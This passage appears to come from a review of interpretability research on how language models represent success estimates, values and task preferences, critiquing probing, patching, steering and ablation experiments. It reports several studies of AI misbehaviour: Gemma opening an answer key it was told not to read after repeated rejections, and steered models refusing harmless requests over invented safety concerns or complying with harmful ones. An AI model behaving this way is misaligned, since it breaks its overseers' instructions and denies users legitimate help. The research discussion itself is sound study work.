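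Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test can also reject genuine directions. In the tiny network, they remove the ignored part from the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so 80% of the effect is lost.

This loss occurs only because they leave the vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires rescaling the vector to length 1, which makes the output 5, so the genuine direction passes. The illusory direction then passes too, because the two directions differ only in parts that don't affect the network's single output. The tiny network therefore can't show whether the test works.

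Wu and colleagues argue, independently of this calculation, that normal inputs also vary along directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful representation may include such directions. If removing them weakens the effect, that alone is not enough to reject the representation.

They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the direction in the MLP layer made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases. If a model's probability for the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, its preference for that name over the wrong one halves, but its answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that three components with such an effect would together change the answer. Both groups found that patches in the MLP layer rarely change the answer and that patches in the residual stream often do, so they disagree mainly about what to conclude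 from the smaller effect.

In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction may fit only that pair. They recommend training on many pairs and testing on others.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how one direction can have more effect than the whole state that contains it. For small changes, the effect of the direction and the effect of the rest of the state add up to the effect of the whole. If this holds approximately here, the rest contributes about −55 percentage points in the MLP layer and about −17 in the residual stream. A direction with a larger effect than the whole state is therefore not necessarily an illusion, but its effect overstates what the network normally gets from that state.

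Training tends to produce this excess because the usual objective keeps rewarding larger effects. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, a trained direction changed a small model's judgment of a movie review three times as much as replacing the whole review did. When they trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared.

Trained directions also tend to find dormant pathways. In Liu and Chen's pronoun task, 81% to 100% of distributed alignment search's successes relied on the planted pathways when those pathways pushed units out of range. In GPT-2, penalizing unusual activity in later layers during training reduced this share to less than 5%.

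### General damage

Ablation can change behavior simply by damaging the network. When removing a probe's direction lowers performance, as in the experiments that *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes, the drop is hard to interpret if the removal also destroyed unrelated information. This is a concern for any ablation of value neurons in a language model, because a damaged model also gives fewer correct answers.

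Tiwari and colleagues took several precautions against this when they ablated features that their truth probe shared with Gemma. They checked that the model still answered "True" or "False" every time. The ablation removed only 5.7% of the activation vector's length on average and changed the model's next-word predictions only slightly.

Their comparison with random features is less convincing. They matched the number of features, but most sparse autoencoder features are inactive on any given input, so removing random ones removes very little of the activation. A fairer control would remove random features that account for as much of the activation as the shared ones.

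Of 90 changed answers in one test, 86 went from "True" to "False" and 4 went the other way. Random damage would probably not produce such one-sided changes. But the model's accuracy did not increase, so the ablation seems to have biased it toward "False" without changing how it assessed individual statements, much as stimulating the striatum may have biased mice toward one side.

Tiwari and colleagues' measurements also confirm that a probe's reading can be a poor guide to behavior. Removing features that only the probe used shifted its reading by 24%, but changed fewer answers than removing the shared features, which shifted the reading by 5%.

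### Controls for editing a value signal

An edit that passes every control in the table probably changes a signal the network uses. The experimenter would still need an option-specific test, like the apple and pear test, to find out whether that signal is an evaluation or a forecast.

| Possible error | Control | Result that reveals the error |
|---|---|---|
| The probe works out the value from the input | Train the same probe on the raw observation | It is just as accurate |
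| The probe reads something correlated with value, such as ball position | Vary that feature while keeping the value fixed | The reading changes |
| The probe reads a direction that the network ignores | Steer with the difference of means and with ridge probes, at equal side effects | They change behavior, but the probe's direction does not |
| The edit pushes later units out of their normal ranges | Hold those units within their ranges | The effect disappears |
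| A trained direction opens a dormant pathway | Patch the whole component, then the direction without its ignored part | Both have little effect |
| A trained direction fits only its training examples | Test it on new pairs | The effect disappears |
| An ablation does general damage | Remove an equal amount along random directions, and test unrelated skills | Random removal has a similar effect, or other skills also suffer |

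## What happens when a language model's estimate of success is changed?

Unlike a chess network or a maze agent, a language model can report its chances of success in words. An experimenter who edits the model's internal estimate of success can therefore measure its reported confidence, how long it stays with one approach, and which option it picks. Raising a general forecast of success should increase the model's reported confidence and persistence, but it shouldn't change which option the model picks. Most experiments so far have deleted the estimate or shifted it for all options at once, so they provide more evidence about persistence than about choice.

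### Prediction errors in text games

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) had Meta's Llama 3 70B play a short text game. In each episode, the model chose left or right, which led to a state marked by an apple or an orange. It then chose left or right again and received points. The first choice never earned points, so the model had to work out from the later points which first choice was better. Its weights stayed fixed, so it could learn only from the record of earlier episodes in its prompt. After seven episodes of random moves, it often found the best pair of choices within the remaining 23. A version with 8 billion parameters stayed close to chance.

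A simulated Q-learner matched Llama's choices better than a learner that counted only immediate points, and much better than a rule that repeated past choices. Demircan and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations and found features that tracked the Q-learner's Q-values. The feature that best matched its temporal-difference error, in the 34th of 80 layers, had a correlation of 0.58 with it. That accounts for only about a third of the variation, and the correlation is probably partly due to chance because the feature was the best of many. The feature also jumped at the right moments when the experimenters changed the rewards or the effects of the moves halfway through a game, which is more convincing evidence.

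Setting this one feature to zero before each choice lowered the model's scores and made its choices less like a Q-learner's. As a control, zeroing the feature in the same layer that correlated least with the error left the choices as consistent with Q-learning as before. This control is fairly weak, because such a feature may hardly be active during the game. Multiplying the error feature by −10 made features in later layers follow the Q-values less closely. The later value estimates therefore seem to depend on the error feature, although a factor of −10 probably also pushes the activations out of their normal range.

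A temporal-difference error is a learning signal, like the dopamine activity in Steinberg's rats. A model without it should learn less about every option, so these results do not show that Llama picks its moves by comparing Q-values. An experimenter could test whether it does by raising the feature for the value of going left in the apple state without changing the value of going right.

Two other tasks suggest that the features are used for prediction. In one, Llama predicted the next moves of Q-learning agents in a 5×5 grid from their previous moves. Its features tracked the agents' Q-values more closely than they tracked the values a Q-learner would form from random rewards, a kind of baseline that Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein recommend for neurons. Zeroing four features that correlated with the temporal-difference error at 0.75 or more made the predictions clearly worse, while zeroing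 uncorrelated features had little effect. But these Q-values described what was good for another agent, and Llama used them to forecast that agent's behavior.

The other task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk through 15 connected words and predicted the next one. Temporal-difference learning can predict future visits to a place by treating each visit as a reward, and one of Llama's features correlated at 0.60 with the errors of such a learner. Zeroing a feature of this kind lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Most words had four possible successors, so even a perfect predictor would be right only about a quarter of the time. Llama may also have played the first game by predicting how a sensible player would continue.

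### Value neurons

Xu and colleagues looked for value neurons, the units whose activity predicts whether a model will reach a correct answer. They trained their probe on one layer at a time and then discarded the units it weighted least. The probe still worked about as well with fewer than 1% of the layer's units left. They named these units after the value neurons in animal brains.

Probes applied to the units before the model had written anything had an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. Question length alone reached 0.62 and did better than the probes in the smallest model, so the units may partly reflect how hard a question looks. At the end of a response, the probes' AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

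To test whether a model needs these units, the researchers set the top 1% in a single layer to zero and had the model solve problems from MATH500, a mathematics benchmark. The model, a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained with reinforcement learning, normally solves 75.2% of them. For comparison, they also zeroed the same number of random units, units chosen by a probe for next-word prediction, and units chosen by Wanda, a method for finding the most important parts of a network.

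| Layer | Value neurons | Random units | Next-word units | Wanda units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 65.8% |

The drop to 1.2% of problems solved is almost too large to support the claim that these units estimate success. The gridworld agent still walks to the apple without its forecast, and a student who can't tell how well a solution is going can still do the algebra. The model has lost much more than an estimate of its chances. The units probably carry other information too, or zeroing them disrupts the later layers.

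Xu and colleagues tested whether zeroing the value neurons damaged the model generally by comparing the effects on reasoning and factual recall. Zeroing those in layer 2 lowered accuracy by 38.2 percentage points on MATH500, 40.2 on GSM8K (school mathematics) and 16.0 on ARC (science questions). On two tests of factual recall, accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one and fell by 3.0 on the other. They take this as a sign that the neurons are specifically related to reward.

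However, the two kinds of task also differ in length. If the damage added a 0.7% chance of a fatal mistake at every step, a 100-step solution would succeed half as often as before, roughly the drop seen on MATH500. A three-step answer would lose only about 2% of its accuracy. A long task that doesn't require judging one's progress, such as copying a long text, would be a better control.

They also note that some units in a language model have much larger activations than the rest, and that zeroing them can be harmful whatever they represent. In layer 2, they zeroed four other sets of units or weights that earlier research had found to be unusually large or influential. The most harmful of these interventions lowered the MATH500 score by 9.4 points, far less than zeroing the value neurons did. But they ran these controls only in that layer, and they still list overlap with large activations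 as a possible confound. They also don't know how much the selection of units would change if they trained the probe on different solutions. They describe the interventions as preliminary and credit an independent, pre-registered replication by Nell Watson with improving their understanding of the results.

The units are not solely a product of reinforcement learning. About 44% of the top 1% of units were the same in the original Qwen-2.5-7B and two versions trained by reinforcement learning, whereas random selection would give about 1%. This could mean that the base model already estimates its success, or that all three models have large activations in the same places.

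The same study identifies "dopamine neurons", units that predict how much a paragraph of a solution raises or lowers the chance of a correct answer. Xu and colleagues had the model write four possible continuations after each paragraph and kept the one with the highest predicted improvement. Average accuracy across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for picking a continuation at random. The predictions select actions here only because the researchers built a search that uses them, just as Leela's value head selects moves when someone runs the program using only that head.

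Zeroing value neurons can't show how a higher or lower estimate of success would affect the model's behavior. Xu and colleagues suggest steering these neurons as a next step. An experimenter could record their activations on an easy problem and insert them while the model works on a hard one. If the neurons encode an estimate of success, the model should become more confident and check its work less, but still be able to calculate.

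### An axis for being on the right track

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) steered an estimate of success in the language model Qwen3-8B. They started from 300 written games in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as including a dash. The player receives only +1 or −1 after each attempt. Once the player discovers the criterion, it gets every paragraph right the first time. A different model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the player's turns, so the experimenters could decide when the player discovered the criterion.

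The researchers ran Qwen on these games and looked at the first paragraph after the discovery. For example, the player might turn "I just ate a sandwich" into "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it". The value axis is the average activation over the words after the dash minus the average over the words before it, averaged over all the games. In layer 21, it separated the two kinds of words with an AUROC above 0.95, even for criteria not used to build it.

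This contrast mixes expected success with other differences. The player can already apply the criterion when it starts the paragraph, so its chance of a +1 is high before it writes the dash. The change at the dash is that the text now meets the requirement. The words after the dash also come later in the paragraph than the words before it, and the new criteria share this difference in position. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the axis may include features peculiar to their method.

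The axis does carry over to other tasks, and position in a paragraph can't explain this. After solving a problem from AIME, a mathematics competition, the model was asked whether its answer was correct. The reading was higher on "yes" than on "no", and the pattern reversed when the model was asked whether the answer was incorrect. Readings were also lower in solutions where the model changed course, and they dropped just before it did.

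The results for computer code are harder to interpret. The reading was higher for correct programs than for corrupted ones, but replacing the variable names with single letters lowered it more clearly than introducing a bug did, even though a program with one-letter names still works. So the axis may respond more to how familiar or tidy the code looks than to whether it will run. Familiarity could also explain why training Qwen on answers from one benchmark raised the reading for new answers from that benchmark but not for answers from another.

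In the steering experiments, the researchers added the axis to the activations at every word. Steering up made Qwen more likely to predict that a partial solution would reach the right answer, and less likely to predict that it would be incorrect. The model also backtracked less often and wrote shorter programs with fewer comments. Steering down had the opposite effects. The researchers detected backtracking by searching for phrases such as "Wait" and "Hold on", so steering may have partly suppressed those phrases rather than the backtracking itself. But a real drop in backtracking would fit the change in stated confidence, since a model that predicts success has less reason to start again.

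All of this is uniform steering, which can't distinguish a forecast from an evaluation.

### Persistence and choice

Jiang and colleagues came closer to an option-specific test by training each of 50 copies of Qwen to pick one particular word, such as "accordion", from lists of four or five words. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely than the other. The copies picked their assigned word 27% of the time before training and 88% afterwards.

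They then placed each word from the list in the model's response and read the value axis there. The preferred word had the highest reading in 21% of the lists before training and in 36.2% afterwards, so training on preferences does affect the axis. But the model picks the preferred word 88% of the time, which means that in at least half of the lists it picks that word even though another has a higher reading. The axis therefore can't fully explain how the model chooses.

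The higher reading also spread to unrelated work. When asked to use their preferred word in the names of functions and variables, the trained models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as they did under upward steering. Other words had little effect, except that words a model had learned to avoid made its programs longer. This suggests that using a word the model was trained to prefer makes it act as if its program were going well.

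In the most informative comparison, which is in an appendix, Jiang and colleagues used the same games to build a "boundary axis" in addition to the value axis. The boundary axis is the difference between the paragraph that follows the player's first +1 and the paragraph that earned it. Both paragraphs satisfy the criterion, but the user has already confirmed the guess when the player writes the later one. The researchers then took lists of words from the user's message and, in the original model without preference training, steered only the tokens of one word in each list.

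| Measurement | Value axis | Boundary axis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred word ranks first in the model's response, before and after preference training | 24.1% and 35.9% | Rises |
| Preferred word ranks first in the user's list, before and after preference training | 19.3% and 20.2% | Rises |
| Original model picks a word when its tokens in the list are steered up | Falls from about 38% | Rises from 37.7% to 44.1% |

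The first two rows cover ten of the trained models, and the last averages over ten words. Steering a word in either direction along the value axis made the model pick it less often, but steering it up along the boundary axis made the model pick it more often. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the value axis tracks the model's confidence in its own course of action, and that the boundary axis tracks how good something is, meaning how likely it is to earn the user's approval.

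This comparison distinguishes a forecast of success from an evaluation of the options, which uniform steering cannot do. When the experimenters raised the value axis everywhere, the model stuck to its approach, but when they raised it for one option, the model did not favor that option. The gridworld agent's forecast of success behaves the same way. An evaluation should change the choice when it is raised for one option, as the boundary axis did. The design resembles Gilg and colleagues' test of their preference vector.

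However, steering along the boundary axis has only a small effect. It changes the model's choice in about 6 of 100 lists and multiplies the odds of picking the steered word by 1.3, whereas preference training multiplied the odds of picking the preferred word by about 20. For the agent at the fork, with a temperature of 0.1, multiplying the odds by 1.3 means adding less than 0.03 to one Q value, when the gap between left and right was 0.2. If the boundary axis is an evaluation, it either has little influence on these choices or only roughly approximates the signal that influences them.

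The model may select the steered word more often because the word is more noticeable, not because it seems better to the model. In the example that Jiang and colleagues give, the model has to select the item that "stands out to you the most". Steering along the value axis is a partial control, since it also disturbed the word's activations but did not raise the selection rate. A stronger control would be to ask the model which word it would remove from the list. If steering makes a word more noticeable, the model should choose it more often in answer to both questions, but if steering makes the word seem better, the model should remove it less often.

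A second possibility is that the boundary axis encodes a belief about what the user will approve of. This is a natural reading because the axis comes from a contrast between guesses before and after the user's approval. The model might then pick the steered word because it wrongly expects the user to like it. An experimenter could check by instructing the model to pick the word the user would like least. If the axis represents expected approval, steering a word up should make the model avoid it.

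Steering the value axis did not change the choice, which also has more than one possible explanation. Preference training hardly changed the axis's readings in the user's message, so the model may not use this direction there. The axis might still influence a choice where the model does use it. Suppose a model considers the options one after another in its written reasoning and settles on the first that seems good enough. Steering up while it considers the second option could make it settle on that one, even if the signal is only a forecast that the current line of thought is going well. Steering during such reasoning would show whether a signal for persistence can also affect which option the model chooses when it considers them one at a time.

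### Reward and punishment in an emoji maze

Words like "accordion" have associations before any training. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) tried to find out what reward does to a language model when the rewarded thing has no such associations. They used reinforcement learning to train several models to move through mazes made of emoji. In one version, ruler tiles were rewarded, card index tiles were punished, and receipts formed the neutral path. Africa's *functional-wellbeing*, a replication still in progress, gives the rewards as +20 for the rewarded tile, −10 for the punished tile and −0.1 for each step along the path.

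Han and colleagues computed a reward vector and a punishment vector from the trained models. The reward vector is the average activation for moves onto the rewarded tile minus the average for the other two kinds of move. They computed the punishment vector the same way for the punished tile. The two vectors were nearly opposite, which suggests a single axis from bad to good.

How surprising this is depends on the path moves. With only two kinds of move, the vectors would be exactly opposite by construction, because each would be the other with its sign reversed. Three kinds of move leave room for other results, but not as much as one might think. If the three averages were equally far from one another, like the corners of an equilateral triangle, there would be no special axis, yet the cosine between the two vectors would still be −0.5. (A cosine of −1 means opposite directions, and 0 means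 unrelated ones.)

Africa reports a cosine of −0.54 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, barely below the −0.5 that an equilateral triangle would give, and −0.86 for a 14-billion-parameter one, similar to the original result. The larger model's cosine was +0.15 early in training, so training clearly changed the arrangement. A Llama model that failed to master the maze ended at +0.09. Han and colleagues also tried subtracting only the path moves. The vectors still pointed in opposite directions, although an equilateral triangle would then give a cosine of +0.5.

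On tasks unrelated to mazes, adding the punishment vector made the models describe themselves more negatively, express more uncertainty, refuse harmless requests and backtrack excessively. The vector also made words for failure and impossibility more likely and aligned with representations of negative emotions. The reward vector had the opposite effects. Han and colleagues call the axis between the two vectors a functional welfare axis, and define functional welfare as an estimate of how well or badly a system is doing relative to its goals. They do not claim that the models experience anything.

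The results held across changes to which emoji earned the reward, the training algorithm, model size and model family. They also largely held when supervised training replaced reinforcement learning, so the axis does not depend on reward as such. It may be enough for a model to learn which moves are right.

When the researchers added a vector from a maze-trained model to a model that had never seen the maze, the second model's mood, confidence and refusals changed in the same way. They found these effects even in models that had only been pretrained. But the axis distinguished good moves from bad ones in the maze only after a model had trained on it, so training seems to have connected the tiles to a direction that was already there. The axis also separated correct from incorrect answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions, even among answers that the model gave with similar confidence.

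If the axis evaluated outcomes, a model that had learned to seek the ruler might come to like rulers elsewhere. Andy Han, the first author, expected this and wrote some of the sentiment questions to test for it. The results were unclear, and Han regards them as null. He doesn't think the models like the rewarded emoji outside the maze, but the team did not study this rigorously.

A null result outside the maze is consistent with a forecast of success, because stepping on the ruler is a sign that things are going well only in the maze. It is also consistent with a goal that applies only in the maze, just as a chess player wants to capture the opponent's queen only during a game. Devaluing rulers inside the maze would be more informative. An experimenter could tell a trained model that stepping on rulers now loses points, and see whether the reading for moves toward the ruler falls before the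 model has stepped on one. The experimenter could then raise the reading for those moves alone and test whether the model seeks rulers again.

The value axis and the functional welfare axis have similar effects on confidence and backtracking, as Jiang and colleagues point out. Measuring the angle between them in the same model would be a simple way to find out whether they are the same direction.

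### Monitoring success and responding to failure

A model's estimate of success is separate from how it responds to a low estimate. Suppose a model puts its chance of success at 20% and starts again whenever the estimate falls below 30%. An experimenter can stop it from starting again by raising the estimate to 50% or by lowering the threshold to 10%. Raising the estimate removes the model's internal signal that it is failing, so it should report more confidence. If the threshold is lowered instead, the model still has that signal and reports 20%, but carries on.

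Steering along the functional welfare axis seems to mix monitoring with responses, because the axis tracks whether answers are correct and steering along it changes refusals and mood. The value axis has the same ambiguity. Steering it up changed both the model's reported chances of success and its backtracking. A higher estimate of success would produce this pattern, but so would a direction that feeds separately into reports and behavior. Steering a struggling model upward to make it calmer may therefore also make it worse at noticing its mistakes.

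In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) raise this concern about all kinds of interventions. They consider the definition by Han and colleagues too far from the ordinary idea of welfare, since it would count any failure at a task as low welfare. They instead define functional welfare as the welfare-like behaviors and dispositions that vary with a model's estimate of how it is doing, and they treat the estimate itself as monitoring rather than welfare.

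The experiments measured frustration and error monitoring in Google's Gemma 3 27B. To provoke frustration, the researchers rejected the model's answers several times in a row, while another model rated the frustration in Gemma's replies from 0 to 10. Rejecting its answers to ordinary requests four times raised the rating by 4.25 points compared with matched conversations. To measure monitoring, the researchers gave Gemma partly written solutions containing an error and counted how often it fixed the error. They then trained copies of Gemma in several ways.

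| Training | Change in the rise in frustration | Change in the rate of repairing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Own solutions in a calm tone, with practice at finding errors | −1.78 | +3.3 to +5.5 points |
| Own solutions in a neutral tone, with practice at finding errors | −1.20 | About the same as before |
| Own solutions in a calm tone, without such practice | −1.18 | −2.0 to −3.2 points |
| A joyful character | −2.11 | −5.2 points |

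The first row shows that training can reduce the response to failure without weakening the ability to find errors. Whether the model could still correct errors depended on practice at finding them, and the calm tone made no significant difference. A fifth method, training on documents that present failure more favorably, also reduced frustration but lowered the repair rate by 22.7 points.

The separation was less complete for misbehavior. Gemma misbehaved in 65% of test cases after seven rejections, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. Nearly all of the increase came from Gemma opening an answer key it had been told not to read. Every trained copy misbehaved less than the original when continuing the same conversation, but most also misbehaved less after neutral replies. Only the joyful character and the documents about failure clearly reduced the extra misbehavior caused by rejection,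 and these two methods damaged error correction the most. In these cases, at least, the researchers did not weaken the harmful response to failure while leaving the monitoring intact.

Each increase of one standard deviation in a probe's reading for frustration or desperation predicted about 30% higher odds of misbehavior, even after Jhaveri and colleagues accounted for the number of rejections. But steering Gemma toward desperation did not reproduce the effect of rejection. Misbehavior fell by 4.0 points, about as much as with a random direction of the same size (4.2 points). The steering changes were small, so this is weak evidence that the direction plays no causal role. Rejection may act through the state that the probes measure or through something else in the conversation, such as the evidence that honest attempts keep failing.

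An experimenter could also apply the repair task to the value axis by steering Qwen up while it reads a solution with a planted error. If steering disrupts monitoring, the model should fail to point out the error even when asked to check each line. If steering changes only the response, the model should find the error when asked, but otherwise continue without correcting it.

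## Can an intervention change what a language model prefers?

Raising the boundary axis at one word in a list made Qwen3-8B pick that word only slightly more often. Other researchers have shifted choices much more by using directions derived from a model's own choices. They have the model make thousands of choices, each between two options, then score the options to fit those choices and look for a direction in the activations that predicts the scores.

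### From choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used such scores to test whether a model's preferences are consistent. The model saw two options, A and B, and had to answer with one letter. They asked every question in both orders, because a model may favor one letter regardless of the option it labels. A model that always answered "A" would pick each option half the time, which counted as no preference.

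They assume that an option's utility varies from one question to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. It is 50% at z = 0 and 84% at z = 1.

Suppose the options are writing a poem, solving an algebra problem and writing a spam email, and each has a variance of 0.5, so that the denominator is 1. Suppose also that the model picks the poem over the algebra 69% of the time and the algebra over the spam 84% of the time. The poem's utility must then be 0.5 higher than the algebra's, and the algebra's must be 1 higher than the spam's. Only these gaps affect the choice, so we can set the spam at 0, which puts the algebra at 1 and the poem at 1.5. With these scores, the model should pick the poem over the spam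 93% of the time. If it does, one scale describes all three preferences. If it usually picks the spam instead, its preferences form a cycle and no set of scores fits them.

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between described states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot, from a set of 500. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). When these models answered open-ended questions, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Linear probes predicted the utilities from the models' activations, with greater accuracy in larger models.

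A good fit shows that the choices are consistent, but not how the model makes them. A model that always predicted what a typical person would choose could produce equally consistent scores.

### Reading a preference for tasks

Gilg and colleagues had models choose between tasks and then carry out their choice. The 6,000 tasks came from five public collections and included real requests to chatbots, competition mathematics and harmful requests. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the activations at the token that ends the user's message. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. On topics left out of the training data, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

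A probe could predict the utilities well just by recognizing the kind of task, if the model liked most fiction and disliked most harmful requests. Gilg and colleagues therefore fitted a second probe to a text encoder, a separate network that turns a text into numbers summarizing its content. This probe predicted the utilities less well than probes fitted to either model's own activations, especially on new topics.

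Changing the preference while keeping the task fixed gives more convincing evidence. In one test, the prompt contained a ten-sentence biography, and the researchers changed a single sentence, for instance from being fascinated by talks on AI to finding them painfully dull. They then compared the probe's readings for 50 tasks under the two versions. The task that matched the changed interest ranked first in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and in 26 of 28 on Qwen. Both versions mention the talks, so a signal for how much a topic stands out should not have differed between them.

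Another test reversed the model's preferences on a large scale. The researchers prompted Gemma to play an evil character who enjoys suffering. They took 500 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless one on the same topic, and wrote fitting answers into the model's turn. They then read the probe at the end of each answer.

| Probe | Harmful minus harmless, ordinary assistant | Harmful minus harmless, evil character |
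|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Only the reading from Gemma's activations changed sign, so under the evil character the probe rated the harmful answers higher. However, the text encoder's difference also shrank by about two-thirds, so part of the change is visible in the words of the conversation. Gemma's reading changed sign only at the end of the answer. At the end of the user's message, and at both positions in Qwen, the difference shrank toward zero without changing sign. The probe tracks small, specific changes in preference more reliably than a complete reversal.

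### Steering the choice between two tasks

Gilg and colleagues then steered Gemma with the probe's direction, the preference vector. They added it to the activations at the words of one task and subtracted it at the words of the other. They did this at layer 23 of 62, with the strength c expressed as a fraction of the average length of the activations at that layer. Changing c from −0.06 to +0.06 raised the probability that Gemma chose the task with the added vector from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The vector worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other was not.

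These endpoints somewhat overstate the effect, because Gilg and colleagues settled on 0.06 as the largest strength after looking at the main results, although they picked the layer on a separate sample of 50 pairs. The project's earlier report, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, described steering's effect as weak but statistically significant, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on how the experimenter steers.

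Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect of steering both. When both tasks were harmless, subtracting the vector from one made Gemma reliably reject it, while adding the vector hardly made Gemma more likely to choose it. This difference is unexpected if the vector simply adds utility, because in the formula above, raising one option by 0.3 has the same effect as lowering the other by 0.3.

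Gilg and colleagues suggest the reason is saturation: Gemma may already value most ordinary tasks about as highly as it can, which leaves little room to raise their value. Results with the evil character support this. It dislikes ordinary tasks, so there is more room, and adding the vector to one of two harmless tasks raised the probability of choosing that task from about 50% to over 70%.

The asymmetry would also make sense if the vector encoded how acceptable a task is. Subtracting it would make a harmless task seem like one to refuse, while adding it would change little because the task was already acceptable. Consistent with this, adding and subtracting had effects of nearly equal size when at least one task was harmful. Adding the vector at every word also raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and subtracting it made Gemma refuse harmless requests over invented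 safety concerns.

But the probe can't be tracking acceptability alone. It also tracks a taste for cheese, which has nothing to do with safety. Refitting the probe without one of the collections of harmful requests hardly changed its direction (the cosine with the original was 0.96). Even a signal for acceptability would rank tasks as better or worse, though more coarsely than a preference does.

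### One model that steers and one that doesn't

In Qwen, the probe predicted utilities even better than in Gemma, but steering with it had almost no effect. The largest change in the probability of choosing the steered task was 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma at the same strength. Raising the strength as much as 40-fold did not help. The Qwen test was a small pilot with ten pairs of tasks and six layers.

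Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word through only some parts of its network, and Gilg and colleagues note that edits to a single direction are known to work less well in such models. The probe may also have found a direction that predicts preferences but has little effect on choices when edited. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a similar case in Llama-3.1-8B, where editing the direction that best separated two cases barely changed which of two conflicting instructions the model followed. Until someone tries other directions in Qwen, the null result is only weak evidence that Qwen doesn't use a preference signal.

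Even in Gemma, the preference vector isn't necessary for choosing. When Gilg and colleagues removed its direction from the activations at every word, Gemma made the same choice as before in 98% to 99% of pairs. Removing random directions left only 75% to 96% of choices unchanged.

Gilg and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that many directions contribute to a choice, so the others can make up for the loss of one. They also mention that a single direction may be too small a part of the activations to matter, but that does not explain why removing random directions had a larger effect. A random direction may overlap with the few very large activations that language models tend to have, and removing it would then damage the model more generally. Whatever the reason, the vector can override Gemma's normal choice without being what Gemma normally uses to choose.

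### Why steering works best at an earlier layer

Gilg and colleagues fitted a separate probe at each layer and steered with that layer's direction. Steering worked between layers 17 and 26, and it worked best at layer 23. The layer 32 probe generalized best, but steering at that layer had much less effect.

An activation-patching experiment helps explain the gap. The researchers ran Gemma on a pair of tasks, then on the same pair in the opposite order, and copied the activations at the end-of-message token from the second run into the first. If Gemma prefers one task, it should answer "A" when that task comes first and "B" when it comes second. If the end-of-message token stores that answer, copying its activations should make Gemma give the wrong letter. Copying them at all layers did so in 57% of cases.

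The same patch at a single layer had almost no effect up to layer 24. At each layer from 28 to 34, it changed more than half of the answers, and from layer 35 on it changed almost none.

So Gemma apparently compares the tasks while information about them is still at their own words, then moves the result to the last token of the message, and finishes reading it there by layer 35. Changing the task words at layer 32 is too late, because later layers no longer get the choice from those words. This doesn't affect the probe, which reads the last token. Jenner and colleagues saw something similar in Leela, where the important square changed from layer to layer.

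The copied activations contain more than the label A or B. In a smaller sample, the patch changed 84% of answers. It still changed 75% when the tasks were renamed from A and B to 1 and 2, but only 31% when both tasks in the receiving prompt were replaced with unrelated ones. Part of the stored information is therefore about a position in the list, and the rest depends on which tasks are present.

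### One direction for several characters

The model's own preferences might also differ from those of a character it plays. Gilg and colleagues tested the vector on six characters besides the ordinary assistant, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil character. For all six, the assistant's probe, applied to the model's activations while it played the character, predicted the character's utilities better than the assistant's own utilities did.

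The evil character's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's but at +0.24 with the probe's predictions. The second correlation is weak, but it should have been negative if the probe only detected what the assistant likes.

Steering carried over more strongly across the six characters, with the same vector raising the probability of the steered task from about 5% to about 95% on average. The vector comes closer to representing what is good by the standards of the character the model is playing. It can't represent a fixed list of good tasks, because the characters want different things.

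The sharing between characters is incomplete. The probe's errors leaned toward the preferences of the character it was fitted to. When the researchers trained a version of Qwen to be a sadist instead of prompting it to play one, the correlations were close to zero in both directions (−0.10 and +0.05). Probes did transfer to eleven characters that other researchers had trained into Llama-3.1-8B, so training a character does not always prevent transfer.

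### Does the vector evaluate tasks?

At least in Gemma, the preference vector meets the three conditions Gilg and colleagues set for an evaluative representation. The vector could still mark the task to do next, make the model follow its character prompt more closely, or make a task stand out.

*Hidden Commitment* (2026) shows that a signal can change a model's choices without any sign that the model likes what it chooses. A Qwen model received two documents that supported different answers, and its final answer followed the second document 51.5% of the time. Steering along a direction for choosing the source raised this to 74.7%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 32.2%.

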